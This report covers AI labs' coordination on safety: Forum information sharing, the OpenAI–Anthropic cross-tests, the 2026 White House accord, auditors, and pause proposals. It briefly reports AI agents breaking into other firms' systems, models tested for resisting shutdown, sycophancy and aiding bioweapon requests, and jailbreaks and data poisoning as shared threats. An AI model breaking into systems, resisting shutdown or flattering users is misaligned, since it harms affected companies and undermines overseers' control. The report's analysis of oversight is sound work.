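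The Forum does not explain on its information-sharing pages how its board votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether a single member could block a new member or stop a joint project. The voting rule matters less for warnings, because no vote can force a member to share what it knows.

### What the 2025 agreement covers

In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement on sharing information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. The full text is not public, but the Forum has described three kinds of information that members can share:

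- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model that make it less safe or reliable. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they get in and what traces they leave.
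- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or operating without human control.

Members have the strongest reasons to share information about jailbreaks and theft, because a jailbreak that works on one lab's model often works on others, and an attacker who steals from one lab may try the next. A capability of concern is harder to report because, as in Ding's model, the warning also reveals to rivals that the lab has made progress.

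Voluntary sharing also works better when several labs have found the same problem. Suppose each lab that finds a problem has a 40% chance of reporting it. If three labs find the same jailbreak and decide independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If only the most advanced lab has a model with a dangerous ability, the chance is 40% at best. The agreement is therefore weakest for dangers that appear first in the leading lab's newest model.

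Before the agreement, the Forum had already tested some ways of sharing information. When Anthropic published several jailbreak methods and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. The Forum now has written procedures for each kind of information, and legal and technical systems that keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026.

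The Forum could act as a neutral third party by collecting reports and removing the sender's name. Its public descriptions do not make clear whether it does this or whether labs send reports directly to each other. This matters to a lab that has found a flaw in its own model, because a report with its name on it would show competitors where it is weak.

### What members say they have exchanged

In the February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum states that members have shared information in the categories the agreement covers, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions in biology or computer security that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The guidance comes with data for testing how models answer them. Some of this material is too sensitive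 to publish, so the Forum plans to share it through trusted channels. In May 2026, the Forum published a brief on sharing information and on reporting and responding to incidents, which is listed among the updates in its *FMF Information Sharing*.

This is good evidence that members use the channel, but it does not show how much. The Forum has not said how many reports members have sent, which members sent them, or whether any member fixed a flaw because of a rival's warning. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the details of each flaw, but a yearly total of reports would reveal almost nothing. The drug companies in eTOX published the number of studies they had pooled without exposing any molecule.

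Sharing is voluntary, so a member that keeps a finding to itself does not break the agreement. A member that used a rival's report to improve its own products would presumably break its confidentiality terms, but the Forum has not published any penalty for this. Members' main protection is that they can stop sharing with a firm they no longer trust. That would hurt the firm but also leave the others with less information.

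The agreement also leaves out companies that an AI accident may harm. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone out of control and broken into other companies' systems. The victims of OpenAI's agents included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers and does not belong to the Forum. The Forum's founding mandate included governments and other outsiders, but only members have access under the 2025 agreement. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

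### Pooling information on companies that copy models

In April 2026, news reports described Forum members pooling information about rivals that copied their models through distillation. Suppose each lab investigates any group of 20 or more linked accounts. A copier that opens 15 linked accounts at each of three labs will avoid investigation unless the labs compare lists and find the group of 45.

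If the labs compared lists, however, each would reveal some of its customers to its competitors, and an honest customer that one lab lists by mistake could lose access to all three. A neutral third party could match the lists and report only the groups that appear on more than one list, much as outside firms compare data for drug companies.

The reports are hard to reconcile with Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns had kept members from any discussion of how to counter distillation. Both accounts could be accurate if members passed on signs of copying but did not discuss a joint response. The accounts may also differ because members became more cautious after their lawyers reviewed the practice.

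Distillation also fits the 2025 agreement poorly. The Forum describes it as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety. A copier may use ordinary paid accounts, and much of the damage is lost sales. The labs argue that the copies may lack the original's safeguards, which makes the problem partly one of safety. But a lab has the same commercial reason to stop a copier even if the copy is safe, so it is hard to tell whether safety or sales matters more to the labs.

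### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond exchanging warnings and tested each other's models. Each lab ran its in-house tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs switched off some safeguards outside the models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because these could have hidden how the models themselves behave. They published their results on 27 August.

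OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier to jailbreak than its own o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and its own for harmful tendencies, such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting being shut down. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. Every model except o3 was, to some degree, too ready to agree with users.

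These findings are more credible because both labs published results that made their own models look worse than a competitor's. But the scores are not exact comparisons. Each lab knew its own models better and had designed its tests while working on those models, so it could have missed problems in the other lab's models or misjudged how to get their best performance.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, neither gave up much that a competitor could use. They worked through the interfaces that outside developers use, so neither received the other's model weights or training data. They tested only released models. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August, so the tests could not have influenced the decision to release it. Testing models before release would be more useful for safety, but it would also reveal a lab's upcoming models to a competitor.

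Either lab could have ended the exercise by withdrawing access, and neither had to fix what the other found or repeat the tests. Around 1 August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Safety testing and competitive use can look alike from outside, since a lab that probes a rival's model for weaknesses also learns what the model does well.

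### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House accord covers each company's own safety controls and does not require companies to share anything with one another. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced it on 29 September 2026, after agents from two of the companies had broken into other firms' systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its four points:

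1. Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. The staff who oversee the models have enough authority to stop them from breaking into computer systems.
3. Outside auditors assess the company's models and controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews reports on the controls.

The auditors are to assess whether the systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An auditor could find that a model does what its designers wanted without judging whether they should have built it.

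The companies do not vote under the accord, so none can block the others' decisions. No company can hold another to its promise, and the administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could pursue people who misuse AI.

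Duball points out that Trump did not mention the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive customers. Breaking a public promise about safety might count as deception. The FTC's chair, Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that follows up on the accord, so the agency is at least involved, but it is unknown whether it would use this power.

The White House collected a similar set of voluntary promises in 2023 but created no way to check them. Researchers later scored the companies on what they had made public about keeping those promises. The six Forum members scored highest, with at least 60% each. But on protecting model weights from theft, the average score across all the companies was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which signed the new accord. A company with good security could score zero if it published nothing about it, so the scores reflect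 openness more than how easy the weights were to steal. The public could not tell whether a company's security was weak or just undisclosed, a problem that outside audits are supposed to solve.

### The December and January deadlines

The September accord set no dates. The six companies agreed on some in early December at a meeting with the government's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments that the White House published after the meeting.

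| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum requirements for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that it is complying |

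Because of these dates, anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor or published a plan. But a company could meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any model, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also writes its own standards, and it has to hire its auditor a month before those standards are due. The promise on board reviews is the weakest, since companies only "aim" to hold the meeting.

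The administration can still embarrass a company that misses a deadline, and the companies have reason to stay on good terms with it. But the companies' political ties could make the administration less willing to criticise them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation that still leaves questions open. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the American broadcaster NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks.

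### Who chooses the auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict rules on who may do them. The question is still fair, because under the accord each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor depends on the company it is judging.

Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from a lab and expects to keep the contract for five more years. It then finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the lab will replace it, and it will lose $10 million. If it stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that the fault becomes public and the auditor loses $60 million in business from other clients, an average loss of $6 million. The auditor does better by staying quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 1 in 6.

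The parties could change this result in several ways. A lab could sign a five-year contract that does not let it drop the auditor over a bad report, so the auditor would not lose $10 million by being honest. An outside body could assign auditors, so that labs could not choose lenient ones. The labs could publish the auditors' main findings, which would make hidden faults more likely to be discovered. For now, the accord leaves these choices to each company.

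### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that would certify auditors, among other tasks. The idea grew out of Google's proposal for a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. In mid-September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported that the three companies were considering such a body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

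Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but changed course when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

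This change removes much of what makes FINRA effective.

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it of nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | No law requires it |
| Government's role | The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | None planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, which shuts a firm out of the business | Not yet announced |

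A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA to escape a rule has to stop trading for the public, but an AI lab could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. Suppose a required test delays a new model by four weeks and costs the lab $200 million in profit, or $50 million a week. If customers' trust in the Authority's approval is worth $150 million to the lab, it gains $50 million by leaving. If insurers and government buyers required approval, raising its value to $400 million, the lab would stay and do the test. Insurers similarly give nuclear operators a reason to follow INPO's advice.

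The Authority would also have to choose a voting rule, and nothing is public about how its founders would vote. If all three had to agree to a new standard, one lab could block any test its next model was likely to fail. Under majority voting, two labs could adopt a test that mainly delayed the third. Outside directors could reduce both risks because they have no models to protect. FINRA, for example, has more governors from outside the industry than from within it. Stan reports that the working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive, but even a strong chief executive would have limited power over a board that the labs controlled.

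### Objections to self-regulation

Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea that labs could police themselves, according to Stan. In the same month, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

Their objection is strongest on pre-release testing, where the labs that write the standard also have to pass it. It is weaker on incident reports, because the labs that run the models are often the first to know that something has gone wrong. The three companies first asked for federal oversight, which makes it less likely that the plan began as a way to avoid regulation, but the body they are now planning would still have no outside supervisor.

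Smaller developers have a different complaint, that a standard can favour the largest firms even if it costs every firm the same amount. Aidan Gomez of Cohere also raised this complaint about the antitrust exemption. If testing a model costs $20 million, a lab with annual sales of $30 billion spends less than 0.1% of its sales on the test, while one with sales of $300 million spends nearly 7%. The Authority could reduce the difference by charging fees in proportion to sales, as Sematech did with its dues, or by requiring the most expensive tests only for the most capable models.

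The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but the Authority, which would certify auditors, may not exist until 2027. Unless the labs agree on a temporary list of auditors, the first ones will start work without a common test of competence or independence. The Authority may later have to decide whether to approve auditors that its own founders have already hired.

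## Proposals for joint decisions on risky AI work

AI labs exchange warnings and have tested each other's models, but each still decides alone whether to train or release a new model. Several proposals would let other labs, a shared auditor or the government hold back work that looks dangerous. Some labs have delayed work on their own, which is simpler but leaves their rivals free to continue.

### Delays that one company decides alone

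On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), no accident or break-in prompted the delay, which helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

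Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research that aims to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models.

OpenAI has held back too. Sam Altman said it had to pause training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed it had paused training its most capable models in September.

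A company can start, extend or end such a delay without anyone else's consent, and it makes no agreement that competition law could forbid. But it may lose ground. Suppose that labs A, B and C advance at the same speed, with B 10 weeks behind A and C 20 weeks behind A. The table shows the leads in weeks if a lab makes no progress while it waits.

| | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | B's lead over C |
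|---|---|---|---|
| No lab waits | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A waits 6 weeks | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| A waits 13 weeks (about 90 days) | −3 | 7 | 10 |
| A and B wait 13 weeks | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| All three wait 13 weeks | 10 | 20 | 10 |

If lab A waits 13 weeks alone, it falls behind B. If A and B wait together, A keeps its lead over B, but C overtakes B, so B has reason to refuse unless C waits too. A real lab would lose less ground, because most of its research continues during a wait.

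### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of several frontier AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development.

The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks so many people could sign because they did not have to agree on when to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An early count listed 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%). Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX's xAI was conspicuously missing. It could be lab C in the example above.

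The letter gives nobody the power to start or stop anything, and it leaves open who would use the tools once they exist. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wants democratic processes rather than individual labs to set the pace of progress.

### Pausing together after a dangerous test result

In 2023, the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed a more specific scheme, which they called coordinated pausing:

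1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain kinds of research and development.
3. The developer notifies the others, which pause related work.
4. The developers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on voluntary promises backed by public pressure, a contract between the developers, a single auditor that tests all of their models, or a law. This choice determines who can stop the work. Under voluntary promises, a lab that doubts a rival's test result can carry on. A shared auditor would settle such disputes if the labs had agreed in advance to obey it.

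Pausing together gives labs less reason to avoid honest testing. A lab that pauses alone for eight weeks after a failed test loses eight weeks to its rivals, so it has a reason to test gently or not at all. If every lab pauses, it doesn't fall behind. However, the other labs then lose eight weeks over a danger that their own models may not pose, and they will want to see the evidence, which may reveal how the leading lab developed the dangerous ability.

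False alarms also do more harm when they stop every lab's work. As in a joint venture, the members could let any one lab trigger a short pause and require a majority vote to extend it.

### Amodei's plan for a pact and then a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei set out three steps, each with a different decision-maker. A company can take the first step alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this and now works with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

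By November, Amodei wanted Congress to settle much of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators.
- Labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.
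- A qualified agency would hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Parekh calls this something close to a license to train. Rivals would have no vote they could use to hold back a competitor, although they could still lobby the agency. A company that disagreed with a decision would have to rely on the administrative process that Amodei wants the law to define.

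Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power, but expects officials to have to make contested judgement calls because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that believes the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down. A reader of its blog objected that no existing law allows this.

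The waiting period would need a careful definition of "much stronger". If the wait applied only to models at least 10% better than the last, a lab could train a series of models, each 9% better than the one before, and never wait.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what the government should limit. In September, Amodei suggested either capping the computing power that labs use for capabilities research or blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. Amodei now prefers blocking models because it rewards labs for making them safer, while Lifland prefers a cap on computing power. Officials can count computing power more easily than they can judge whether safeguards are adequate, but a cap would slow careful and careless labs equally.

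Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, labs would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say who would enforce the limits.

| Proposal | Who could hold work back | Who could let it resume | If the labs disagree |
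|---|---|---|---|
| One company's delay | That company | That company | Rivals carry on |
| Coordinated pausing by promise | Each lab, after any lab's failed test | Each lab | A lab that disputes the result carries on |
| Coordinated pausing with a shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Members must obey or leave |
| Amodei's proposed law | A government agency | The agency | The agency decides |
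| OpenAI's shared limits | Nobody named | Nobody named | No rule |

### Which safety research rivals can share

Labs that cannot agree on a pause may still be able to do safety research together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined such cooperation between rival states, such as the United States and China. They considered four dangers of joint research: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

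| Research area | Example | Main risk of sharing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware and security | Safer |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Members push for rules that favour themselves | Safer |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Partners use it to build more capable or harmful AI | Riskier |
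| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testing methods also improve the model | Riskier |

Verification is safer because it usually checks a claim that a developer has already made instead of uncovering something new about its model. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know.

Evaluations are riskier because a tester has to get the best possible performance out of a model. One early method, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

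The division between safer and riskier areas is not absolute. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can share general software for running tests, tests for false or biased answers, and ways to check the systems that monitor AI models. But some verification methods require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips.

Research on making models behave well can be especially hard to share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models safer and more useful, so a lab that shared a better version with a rival would also be improving the rival's product. By contrast, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

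These judgements come from expert reasoning rather than measurement, and they concern states. National security is less of a concern between two American labs than between states, but lost sales are more of one, so methods for getting the best out of a model are even more sensitive between the labs. Recent experience supports the general pattern. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only released ones. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

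### A jointly owned research body

Bucknall and colleagues also discuss a computing cluster that several states would build and run together for safety research, as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. The partners could use the cluster to test verification methods, for example by recording what each of them runs on it. As a warning, Bucknall and colleagues note that the international fusion project ITER is nine years behind schedule.

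If AI labs owned such a body, it would resemble a research consortium. Its board could start or stop the body's own projects, but it could not block anything a member did in its own laboratories. A member that lost a vote could withdraw its money and staff, so the members would have little reason to deadlock over small projects. They might deadlock over publication, however. If the body found a training method that made models more honest and more capable, labs that were behind would vote to share the details at once, while the leader would want to withhold them. The members would have to settle this in the founding agreement, before anyone knew who would benefit.

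A body that set conditions for its members' models would have far more power. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) suggests that the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could set checkpoints for models to pass as they become more powerful. A lab close to a checkpoint would then have a direct interest in where the other labs set it.

### Outsiders who lose and outsiders who catch up

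A pact among the leading labs, like an antitrust exemption, raises the objection that they would write the rules for smaller developers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused them of forming a "cartel", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The law Amodei now proposes would partly answer this objection, because officials would make the final decisions and the law could be limited to the most capable models.

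Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also worry that a strict waiting rule might in practice forbid the release of the strongest open models. Once a lab has published a model, nobody can make its users wait 60 days before using it to build the next one. In the summer of 2026, supporters of open models published a letter defending them. Anthropic did not sign it, and stated separately that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison 2026). That statement does not cover how a waiting period would apply to such models.

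A pact that leaves out some developers also lets them catch up, as lab C does in the example. This may matter most for China. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but expects domestic rules and limits on chip exports to accomplish a lot without it. The danger of outsiders catching up is smaller if they depend on copying the leaders, because they would then slow down too.

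### Whether anyone can check the promises

Senator Bernie Sanders said in September that nobody could trust technology leaders to keep their pledges to slow down, and called for binding international rules. Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, who resemble the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They can report a broken promise but cannot stop the work unless a law or contract gives them that power. An evaluator inside one lab also learns nothing about the others, so a pact would need evaluators at every member lab.

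A waiting period is easier to check than many promises, since a company's computer records can show who used a new model. But Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only capabilities research, and the purpose of each use is harder to judge because the same code may serve both safety and capabilities research.

### How much time the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project modelled how far each delay would push back future milestones. Lifland reports the median results.

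| Delay | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every advance | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every advance | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, mainly because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, and all of the results are highly uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods assume a wait for every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

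Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that humans cannot stop, a 14-day wait for each would delay that AI by 84 days, even if no research continued during the waits. By the same method, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Lifland's much lower figures suggest that the delay depends heavily on what labs may still do while they wait.

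Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's essay announcing the delay called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how much the delay hurts Anthropic and Lifland is measuring how much it helps everyone else. If a delay sets the company back substantially and gives the public only days, it is a poor substitute for a rule that binds all labs. The forecast does not count the security work that Anthropic did during the delay, although the company could have done much of it without one.

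### Critics of the motives and critics of the ambition

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic's position matters because, as in the example above, the leader keeps its whole lead when all three labs wait. Amodei presents this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would give the labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The objection applies less to Anthropic's own delays, which do set it back against its rivals, and to the employees, most of whom do not set their company's strategy. President Trump went further and called the warnings about AI "hoaxes".

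Other critics think the proposals ask for too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the employees' letter "softpedaling" because it says only that a better future is "not guaranteed", which plays down the risk that AI destroys civilisation. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate", so encouraging other labs to match it while racing them achieves little. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop at once, whatever its rivals do.

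Amodei describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits. Lifland would have the United States pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if the talks fail. They disagree partly about whether China would respond to such a signal, which nobody has tested.
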